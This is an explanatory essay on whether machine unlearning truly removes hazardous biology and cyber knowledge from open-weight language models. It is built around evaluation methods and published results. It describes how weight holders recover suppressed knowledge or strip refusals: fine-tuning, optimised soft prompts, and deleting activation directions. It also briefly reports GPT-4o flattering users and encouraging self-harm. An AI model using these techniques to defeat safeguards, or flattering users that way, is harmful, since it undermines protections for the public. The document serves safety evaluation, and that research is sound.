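# Knowledge removal against attackers who hold the model's weights

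## What holders of the weights can do, and what a claim of removal says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, which sets the values of several billion numbers called weights, or parameters. These numbers store what the model has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. These models are called closed. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. These models are called open-weight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, so dangerous abilities that appear in closed models may soon appear in open-weight ones.

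Training text includes some material that could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer, and some of that knowledge ends up in the model's weights. Developers usually respond by training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Machine unlearning is more ambitious. The developer trains the finished model further to remove a whole body of knowledge, so that a user who gets past the refusals still can't obtain it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity this way, mainly with closed models in mind. Whether their argument also applies to published weights depends on what a person holding the weights can do and on what exactly the developer claims to have removed.

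### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by matrices of weights and sends the result to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same. An attacker with a copy of the model can interfere with either.

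In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to lower the loss fastest. It adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished model with a much smaller set of texts.

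Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the correction has about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. Training therefore needs far less memory and can run on a smaller machine. Adding BA to W afterward gives an ordinary model again.

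### How unlearning trains a model to forget

Unlearning is itself a kind of fine-tuning, with two sets of text. The forget set stands for what the model should lose, and the retain set for what it should keep. The loss has a term for each:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The number α sets how much the developer prioritizes keeping the rest. In the simplest version, L_forget is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set with its sign flipped, so that training makes the model worse at predicting those texts. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this gradient ascent in their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They explain that it is hard to limit to the targeted facts because many facts share the same weights, and changing the weights to remove one fact disturbs others.

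Li and colleagues worked on the activations instead. They gave the original model one prompt that called it a novice in a hazardous topic and another that called it an expert, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a vector v that points, roughly, from expert to novice. Write h_old(x) for the original model's activations on a text x at one chosen layer, and h_new(x) for those of the model in training. The two terms are then averages of squared distances:

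L_forget = average of ‖h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c·v)‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over the retain set

On hazardous text the activations move toward the novice's by an amount that c controls. On harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, they stay put. With a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the parts of MMLU nearest the target, virology and computer security, suffered badly. (Later papers mostly test a variant from the same team called RMU, which pushes the activations toward a random vector.)

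The formula has no term for whether the information is still in the weights. It rewards different activations on certain texts, and Li and colleagues found that they could achieve this by updating only three layers, which is reason to suspect that much of the old knowledge remains. Simple classifiers they trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance at recovering it, and an automated prompt search that defeated the original model in under 50 steps failed against the unlearned model after 2,500. But that search used only one question from each of two subjects, and Li and colleagues concede that the method does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into an open model.

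### Three levels of access

An attacker with prompt access can send text and read the model's replies, sometimes with the probabilities of the possible next words. The company running the model can filter questions and answers, keep logs and close accounts.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer can query the result without seeing its weights. An attacker can do much more this way than by prompting. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to break the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But before anyone uses the trained model, the company can inspect the examples, test the model and, as Li and colleagues proposed, run unlearning again.

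The developer can't respond to what an attacker does with a downloaded copy of the full weights. The attacker can run the model without the filters, which are separate programs, and can also do any training that the fine-tuning service allows, without its inspection. Any attack that works through prompt access or the fine-tuning service therefore works at least as well on a downloaded copy of the same model.

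Someone who holds the weights can also use attacks that neither service allows. He can read the activations and alter them mid-computation, round the weights to fewer digits, delete some of them, or average them with another model's. He can also compute exact gradients, which let him optimise an attack instead of guessing. Che and colleagues compared five attacks on a model's input with six on its activations or weights, and found that the activation and weight attacks needed less computation than the best input attacks. He can also combine methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their models and put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, and none of the defences they tried withstood both together.

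Someone who holds the weights can also keep retrying an attack that fails. If an attack works one time in a hundred and each try is independent, 300 tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A company might notice 300 odd-looking jobs on its server, but nobody sees them on a home computer, where each failure uses only some electricity and time.

The developer also cannot take back a published model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. An attack invented two years from now will work on a file downloaded today,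 so the developer has to choose a safeguard before release to protect against methods that may not exist yet.

Tests often give the attacker much less access than releasing the weights will. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations of unlearning let the attacker use only prompts. Developers have done the same with models they released. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for the open-weight models Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no attacks on the weights or activations.

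### Suppression and removal

A chance-level score describes a model's answers, and there are very easy ways to produce one. For example, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment that left the weights unchanged and only added a prompt instruction, which anyone with the weights can delete. Accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions fell in every subject, and in biology it fell slightly further than under one of the unlearning methods that edit the weights.

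*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of certain training data on a model's parameters from suppressing what the model outputs. Treating the two as interchangeable leads people to expect things of unlearning that it cannot deliver. *SoK* (2025), another survey, lists suppression methods that act on the input, the activations or the final word probabilities. Any of these may be good enough for a company that controls the server, but an attacker who holds the weights can extract knowledge that was only suppressed. In what follows, suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge although its weights still hold it. Removal means that the weights help an attacker no more than those of a model that never learned the material.

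Shankar and colleagues add a level between the two, where the knowledge inside the model is weaker but not gone. They conclude that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence when the knowledge is hazardous, and that no method they reviewed achieves it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with an exact standard. Training involves chance, so repeatedly training on a dataset D without a subset F, the forget set, would produce a spread of slightly different models. A procedure counts as unlearning if the models it produces have nearly the same spread, within a stated tolerance. A low score does not establish unlearning by this standard, since a model retrained without F may still answer some of the questions correctly, by inference or from other sources. Yoon and colleagues advise readers to ask what any claim guarantees and which reference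 model it uses. They class the WMDP questions, which most work on hazardous knowledge relies on, as a measure of suppression.

Their standard fits hazardous knowledge poorly, as they acknowledge. No set list of documents makes up "dangerous biology", so somebody has to decide which ones count. A defender also cares more about whether an attacker is better off than about whether two distributions of models match in every respect. The reference model is still worth keeping.

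### A working definition

Let U be the unlearned model and N a model that never saw the hazardous material but is otherwise as similar as possible. Let S be the score on questions about that material, and let a(U) be the model that results when an attacker applies attack a to U. The developer's claim is then:

S(a(U)) − S(a(N)) ≤ ε, for every attack a that costs no more than B

Whatever the attacker does within budget B, he scores at most ε points more starting from the unlearned model than from the never-taught one. B covers data, computation, money and skill. The inequality limits only how far U can exceed N. If U ends up below N, the attacker has gained nothing.

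We compare the unlearned model with N, the never-taught model, because fine-tuning on biology papers would improve any model's answers to biology questions, even if it had no hidden knowledge. Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 26% to 66%, as Che and colleagues did with one model, and the same attack brings N to 45%. The residue, meaning the help that the weights still gave, is the 21 points between 45% and 66%, not the full 40-point gain. If the developer had promised an ε of 5, the claim would be false because the residue is larger than that.

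The 21-point difference in scores slightly understates the difference in knowledge, because a model can guess some answers correctly. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 66% then corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers, and 45% to knowing about 27%, a difference of 28 points.

The claim needs a budget. Without one, "nobody can get this knowledge out of the model" is false of every published model, because an attacker with enough resources can train a new model from scratch. The comparison with N also becomes uninformative, because that attacker ends up with the same model whether he downloaded U or N, so the gap is zero however badly the unlearning went. Attacks short of full retraining can also hide the difference. In the invented example, a much longer round of fine-tuning might bring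 both models to 70%, and an evaluator who ran only that attack would report no residue. The claim therefore has to hold "for every attack" up to B, including the small ones.

Researchers who work on open weights mostly accept this. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that a defence can at best make this laborious. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) exclude any attacker who has the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the existing one by training a new model on its outputs. They count how many training steps the remaining attackers need.

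Another way to test removal is to fix a score and measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach it, rather than fix the amount of fine-tuning and compare scores. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) do this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They left medical text out of a model's training data and periodically took a training step that made the model worse at medical text. Then they fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an ordinary model does. At about one billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for a model that had only had the medical text left out. Readers can judge this result because it states the amount of fine-tuning and includes a control. The difference is about twentyfold, but two million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked their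 models with 305 million.

The definition is hard to apply. N seldom exists, because building it means training a second model from scratch, which for a large model costs about as much as the first. How much of the target knowledge N contains depends on how strictly its makers filtered its training text, so two honest laboratories could measure different residues in the same unlearned model. Nobody can try every attack, either. Che and colleagues point out that, in general, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Failed attacks therefore make a claim of removal more plausible but cannot prove it, and a single successful attack within the budget refutes it.

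### WMDP-Bio, the usual yardstick

For S, most work on hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) of Li and colleagues. Its most studied part is the biology set, WMDP-Bio. Specialists wrote the four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The version of the paper cited here has 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology. The set in current use is smaller, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.

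Because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous, the questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge as a proxy for it. Li and colleagues had some evidence that scores on the proxy reflect hazardous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

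WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can pick out a fact. Making a weapon also takes planning, laboratory skill and troubleshooting, and O'Brien and colleagues state that the test does not measure a model's ability to help with these. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. Once the weights are published, even a low score offers little reassurance, because it does little to predict the score after an attack.

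The format also lets a model answer some questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. This weakens the invented example above, because the never-taught model that reached 45% after fine-tuning might have learned some biology or might only have learned to prefer long answers. The control helps, because both models can use the same trick, but the comparison can still mislead. Unlearning may have disturbed one model's test-taking habits, and an attack that only restores those habits would look like it had recovered knowledge.

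O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner versions. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side; the evaluator measures how probable the model finds each answer separately and takes the most probable one. The choice of version can change the conclusion. When they attacked the activations of their never-taught models, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but hardly changed on the second version. They suspect the attack had taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests.

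Even a clean test cannot reliably detect small amounts of remaining knowledge. On WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Assuming the two models' errors are independent, a gap of less than about 4 points could be noise. A single run of the test is therefore not enough to verify a developer's promise of an ε of 1.

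## Optimised input vectors that bring back unlearned answers

A weight holder can attack an unlearned model without changing its weights, by feeding it input vectors that don't correspond to any words. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, did this to models trained to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of invented authors, and recovered many of the missing answers. Later researchers doubted that the answers had come from the models, because the vectors can hold so much information that the attacker may have put the answers in them himself.

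### How a search finds vectors that match no word

A language model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The model's layers can also process vectors that are not in the table. A company's server accepts only text, so its customers can use only those 32,000 rows, but someone who holds the weights can insert any 4,096 numbers. A few such vectors placed next to an ordinary question make up a soft prompt.

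He finds useful vectors by the same procedure that trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. He picks a target text y that he wants the model to produce after a question q and a soft prompt e. The loss measures how improbable the model finds that text:

L(e) = −log P(y | q, e)

The program lowers this loss by adjusting e in repeated small steps:

e ← e − η · ∇L(e)

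Here η sets the step size. Searching over words is much slower because words are discrete, so the program has to swap tokens and test the results. Schwinn and colleagues needed about nine steps on average to overcome refusals with soft prompts, which they described as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over words.

The search used target text that began an answer without giving it, so the model had to supply the rest. For questions about the invented authors, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". For each Harry Potter question, GPT-4 wrote an opening that agreed to answer it but left the answer out.

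### The Harry Potter and invented-author tests

The Harry Potter model was a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to forget the books. According to Schwinn and colleagues, it was the only publicly available unlearned language model at the time. They wrote 55 questions with short answers. When asked for the name of Harry's godfather, the unlearned model gave a rambling answer about a detective novel, but with a soft prompt it answered Sirius Black.

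They generated a new answer after each of 100 steps of the search, and counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of the 100 answers. In the strongest version, they also decoded the activations of the middle layers into words, in case one of those layers still produced an answer that later layers suppressed.

| Model and method | Answers checked per question | Questions answered |
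| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, one soft prompt for all questions | 100 | 25.5% |
| The same, reading every layer | 100 per layer | 30.9% |
| The same, scored on questions not used in the search | 100 per layer | 28.6% |

The attacked model's 30.9% overstates how much the attack recovered relative to the original model's 34.5%, because the attacked model had hundreds of tries or more per question and the original had one. Random sampling, which uses no optimised vectors, did almost as well as the soft prompts. When Schwinn and colleagues combined the two, the score reached 38.2%, higher than the original model's, so the extra tries clearly inflate it. The soft prompts did make each try more likely to succeed, with about 9.7% of the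 answers right once the vectors had triggered the target opening, compared with 3.6% for sampling. An attacker who doesn't already know the answer would still have to pick it out from about nine wrong ones.

This way of counting would be useless on a four-option test such as WMDP-Bio, because ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time.

For the second test, Schwinn and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They trained Llama 2 on TOFU, then made it unlearn 1% of the data, either by gradient ascent or by a variant that also trains on the retain set. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with soft prompts. Soft prompts fitted to a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the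 others. ROUGE-1 also counts ordinary words, so a fluent answer with the wrong facts gains points. The obvious control was the original Llama 2, which had not been trained on these authors, but Schwinn and colleagues did not report attacking it.

### Room for the answers

Each number in a soft prompt usually takes up 16 bits of memory, so 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each hold 20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so the answer key for WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,300 questions, takes about 2,600 bits, or roughly 1/500 of what the soft prompt can hold.

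A model can't use every bit in a vector, so this figure is too high. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can use. They froze a model, optimised a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text, and calculated how much of the text's information came from the vector rather than from the model's own ability to predict English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector supplied about 4,500 to 4,900 bits, or about 7% of its raw size. The amount was nearly the same for novels and for random strings of words. One vector can therefore still carry more than the whole answer key needs, at least in this model. Smaller and older models used far less, some of them under 500 bits.

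However, reciting a text in order is easier than correctly answering whichever question comes up. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes the vectors' high capacity to how easily they steer the model's attention, rather than to a dense encoding of meaning. So a vector that can make a model recite 2,600 bits of text may not be able to supply 2,600 bits of answers.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested the objection directly. They applied seven unlearning methods to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that had learned TOFU. These included negative preference optimisation, a 2024 method that trains the model to treat forget-set answers as undesirable. For each question, they then counted how many vectors they needed to make the model produce the correct answer. On Llama 2, the unlearned models needed between 3.06 and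 3.40 vectors on average, and the model that had learned TOFU and not unlearned it needed 2.95. The original Llama 2, which had never seen the authors, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. (The Llama 3 results are similar, but Llama 3 came out after TOFU, so it may have seen the material.)

Optimised vectors also made models produce strings of random characters, which no training text could have taught them. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, each takes about 6.6 bits to specify, so 400 take about 2,600 bits, the same size as the answer key above.

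Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts cannot audit unlearning, and *SoK* repeats this conclusion. It holds for the attack that Chen and colleagues ran, which used the correct answer as the target text and fitted separate vectors to each answer. An attacker who does this already has the answer and learns nothing. But Schwinn and colleagues left the answer out of the target, so their search could not have copied "Sirius Black" from it into the vectors. Their scores also fell when they used more vectors. With one shared soft prompt, they recovered answers to 30.9% of questions using one or five vectors and 25.5% using twenty. If the vectors had been storing answers, adding more should have raised the score.

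The Harry Potter result is therefore good evidence that the model still held some of the knowledge, though the score is a poor measure of how much. The invented-author result is weaker evidence because nobody knows how the original Llama 2 would have scored with the same soft prompts.

### Where the answers could have come from

Input vectors with enough capacity to store the answers to a test can only pick them up during the search if the attacker supplies them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, overlook this when they apply the capacity count to an attack that uses ordinary text. Jakub Łucki and colleagues had optimised a prompt of 100 tokens against an unlearned model and reached nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, just enough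 for the answers to 55% of the questions, which need about 1,430. But the search had used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so it couldn't have learned the other answers from those.

Some of the knowledge in the recovered answers could have come from the original model, which still knew the biology, because the search also rewarded prompts that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. An attacker who has the original has no need to attack the unlearned copy, and an evaluator who uses the original in the search may add knowledge that the unlearned model doesn't contain.

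An experiment by Feng and colleagues casts doubt on such scores. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that model. When they put this prompt before the questions given to the ordinary version of the model, which had not undergone unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as the prompt adding knowledge. The prompt may instead have drawn out biology that the model already knew, or made it better at multiple-choice tests. Whatever the explanation, a model that had lost no knowledge gained 14 points, so an evaluator cannot count a similar gain in an unlearned model as recovered knowledge.

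### Controls that separate recall from injection

An evaluator can block most of these routes by using the same soft prompt for all questions and scoring it only on questions left out of the search. A separate soft prompt for each four-option question needs to encode only two bits to supply the right letter. A shared prompt fitted to 100 such questions is optimised against 200 bits of answers, but none of those are answers to the scored questions.

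Held-out questions can still share patterns with the ones used in the search. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran into this problem before anyone used soft prompts against unlearning. To find out how many facts were stored in BERT, an early language model, they optimised vectors that made it fill in blanks about birthplaces, employers and so on. They fitted the vectors on one set of facts and scored them on another. The vectors reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the best prompts made of words. Then they repeated the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which held no facts, and the vectors still produced some correct answers. Most came from always giving the most common answer. For instance, the correct answer was Antarctica for 72% of the questions about continents.

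TOFU also has patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on questions about some of the invented authors. It then did better on questions about the others, although knowing about one invented author should reveal nothing about another. On WMDP-Bio, a soft prompt trained on a handful of questions could pick up the longest-option rule and raise the model's score far above chance on the rest.

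The comparison with a never-taught model accounts for such patterns, because they can raise both models' scores. But the evaluator must run the search again from the start on the never-taught model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that soft prompts of 80 vectors, fitted to overcome one model's refusals, did not work on other models whose input vectors had the same length. Vectors copied to the never-taught model would therefore score badly because of the poor fit, making the residue look larger than it is. A random model like Zhong and colleagues' is a poorer control than a never-taught one, because the search is harder on a random model and may miss patterns that it would find in a working one.

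If the unlearned model still scores higher than the never-taught model on held-out questions, its weights held knowledge that the never-taught model's did not. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators also publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may bring in. That would make results easier to compare, although they count bits of capacity, which measures only how much information could have entered.

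Attacks that mix methods are harder to interpret. *POPS* (2026) attacks unlearned models that handle both images and text by optimising prompts and perturbing the weights. It reports 82% recovery, compared with 48% for a standard search over ordinary tokens. Recovery dropped substantially without the prompt optimisation, but the attack also changes the weights, so the 82% does not measure what prompts alone can do.

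### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence of removal, because the search may have missed an input that works. In Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, soft prompts fitted to individual questions answered at most 25.5% of the Harry Potter questions, while soft prompts shared across questions answered 30.9%. Any shared prompt could also have been used for a single question, so the individual searches missed prompts that would have worked. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that these searches fitted the target phrase too closely. Chen and colleagues sometimes had to restart a search from a different random starting point, up to ten times for one string, before it worked.

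When weaker attacks fail, this gives even less assurance that the knowledge is gone. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU scored 30.2% on WMDP-Bio, and the most effective of several prompt changes, adding filler text in Latin, raised this only to 33.4%. Li and colleagues' prompt search also failed, but that did not prove removal, since Łucki and colleagues' improved search succeeded against the same kind of model.

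A soft prompt also cannot change the weights. If unlearning has damaged the layers that turn a stored fact into an answer, there may be no input that produces the answer, even though the fact is still stored. Fine-tuning can repair those layers. Feng and colleagues treat the success of fine-tuning as an upper limit on what prompts can achieve, citing a comparison of eleven attacks by Che and colleagues that includes attacks on embeddings. A developer who has tried only soft prompts has therefore not tested the strongest attack that a weight holder can run.

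## Removing directions from a model's activations

Someone who holds the weights can also change the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt. In 2024, two groups did this to a copy of Zephyr-7B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology with RMU, the random-vector variant of Li and colleagues' method. They deleted one component of the activations, which restored most of the lost score without any training.

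### What RMU does to hazardous text

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Before training starts, the program draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed from then on. The forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

where h_new(x) is again the activation at one chosen layer and c is a large number. The retain loss is the same as before. Zephyr has 32 layers, and RMU retrains only three early ones, so the other 29 keep their old weights.

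Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the RMU model with the original on hazardous prompts. The two models' activations were similar up to the chosen layer, where the RMU model's suddenly became much larger and pointed in a different direction. The RMU model replied with line breaks and stray words. Arditi and Chughtai describe this as flooding the model with "junk". Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain the gibberish theoretically, arguing that pushing activations toward a random target lowers the model's confidence in every next token.

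Crude cues set off the shift. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. It began with sensible advice about washing hands, then drifted into nonsense. In one test question, the shift started at a fragment of the word "virulence" and affected nearly every token after it. When they changed the spelling of the words that triggered the shift, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. RMU seems to work much like a keyword filter inside the network that leaves the biology knowledge in place.

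### The shift and its removal in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, and later layers read the answer to a question from the sign of the second. In the original model, a question whose answer is yes gives (1, 2) and one whose answer is no gives (1, −2). Unlearning then adds a shift of 10 along u = (1, 0):

yes: (1, 2) → (11, 2)

no: (1, −2) → (11, −2)

The second number, which carries the answer, hasn't changed, but later layers can hardly use it because each layer first rescales its input to a standard length. Scaled to length 1, (1, 2) becomes (0.45, 0.89) and (11, 2) becomes (0.98, 0.18), which leaves the second number at a fifth of its former size.

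The attacker doesn't know u, but he can estimate it. He runs the same hazardous prompts through the original and the unlearned model, averages the activations of each, and subtracts one average from the other. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (11, 0), so the difference is (10, 0). Scaled to length 1, this gives the direction r = (1, 0). He then removes from every activation h whatever part of it lies along r:

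h′ = h − (r·h) r

For the yes question this gives (11, 2) − 11·(1, 0) = (0, 2), and for the no question (0, −2), so later layers get the answer at full size again. Deleting a direction in this way is called direction ablation, while adding a multiple of a direction is called activation steering. The deletion also removes the 1 that the original model had in the first coordinate. This loses one of the two dimensions in the example, but only one of 4,096 in Zephyr. A weight holder can make the change permanent by editing the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component along r.

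The attack is easier in this example than RMU's formula implies. The forget loss is lowest when every hazardous activation equals c·u exactly. Both questions would then give (10, 0), and deleting r would leave (0, 0) for both, so the attacker could not recover either answer. The attack can work only because training does not fully reach that target.

### How much came back

Arditi and Chughtai deleted one such direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. This closed about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on WMDP's biology questions, and about 45% on its cybersecurity questions. The model wrote fluently again, though at least one of its fluent answers was wrong. They suspected that deleting a direction could not recover the rest, because training might have repurposed neurons that once helped with biology to produce the junk instead. Their preliminary experiments on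 this were inconclusive.

When Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer, the remaining gap in biology closed too. The RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Deleting the directions at the three retrained layers was enough to produce this recovery, and the MMLU score barely changed.

The attack probably did not supply the answers itself, as a soft prompt might. A projection only removes a component of an activation, the attack uses the same few directions for all 1,273 questions, and nobody optimised those directions against an answer key. But computing them required the original model, so Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. Accuracy then reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the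 harmless text, closing roughly two-thirds to 70% of the gap. MMLU fell by three to five points. These figures are more relevant to a developer who publishes only the unlearned model.

The team also attacked a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and one they had only trained to refuse, with a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

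| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the best single layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Deleting a direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

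Reading the layers, which translates their activations into answer letters without changing anything, recovered almost nothing from the RMU model. Yet the same model answered as well as the original once the shift was removed, so reading scrambled activations can fail even when the weights still hold the knowledge. This also casts doubt on the reassurance that Li and colleagues drew from their classifiers, which likewise only read the activations.

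NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also did more damage, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and deleting directions lowered it further to 45.6%. NPO's recovered scores are hard to interpret because they are close to the 46% that a model can get by always picking the longest option. The RMU score is too high to be explained this way.

In a reply to Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of the WMDP researchers wrote that they were no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a more robust kind of refusal.

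Others have since found the same weakness in other unlearned models. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal project, tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. Removing directions restored 57% and 61% of the lost score in two versions that used RMU or a variant of it, while removing random directions had no such effect. Two versions made with other methods showed no confirmed recovery. An NPO version regained 64%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so the gain may mean little. *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, an informal post, attacked LUNAR, a method whose change to the weights amounts to almost a single direction. Deleting that direction restored every forgotten answer in the test, but finding it also required the original weights.

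The Llama 3 project also checked whether the models' written reasoning supported their answers. Among the RMU-type models' answers that became correct after the deletion, only 40% to 47% had supporting reasoning. This doesn't necessarily mean that the other recoveries were false, because the share was only 60% to 63% even among answers that had been correct all along. Unlearning had evidently damaged the models' reasoning in general. The samples were small, but an attacker who needs an explanation still gets less from these models than their multiple-choice scores suggest.

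### Refusal has directions of its own

The best-known use of direction ablation is to stop models from refusing requests, rather than to remove knowledge. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compares a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting the direction of this difference made models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal may involve more than one direction, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and some components of refusal remain after a deletion.

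Calculating a refusal direction resembles the attack on RMU, but it compares one model's activations on two kinds of prompt, whereas the strongest form of the RMU attack compares two models' activations on the same prompts. Deleting a refusal direction stops the model from refusing, but its answers are still limited by the knowledge it can retrieve.

The Llama 3 project tested whether its variant of RMU suppresses knowledge through the same mechanism as refusal. Deleting the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP-Bio score did not rise measurably, and the confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points. Deleting the direction computed from the forget set raised the same model's WMDP-Bio score from 34.3% to 57.9%. This is good evidence that the two mechanisms are separate, but it comes from one model. With the other five, either the project could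 not find a refusal direction that worked cleanly, the model hardly refused anything to begin with, or its text was too garbled to judge.

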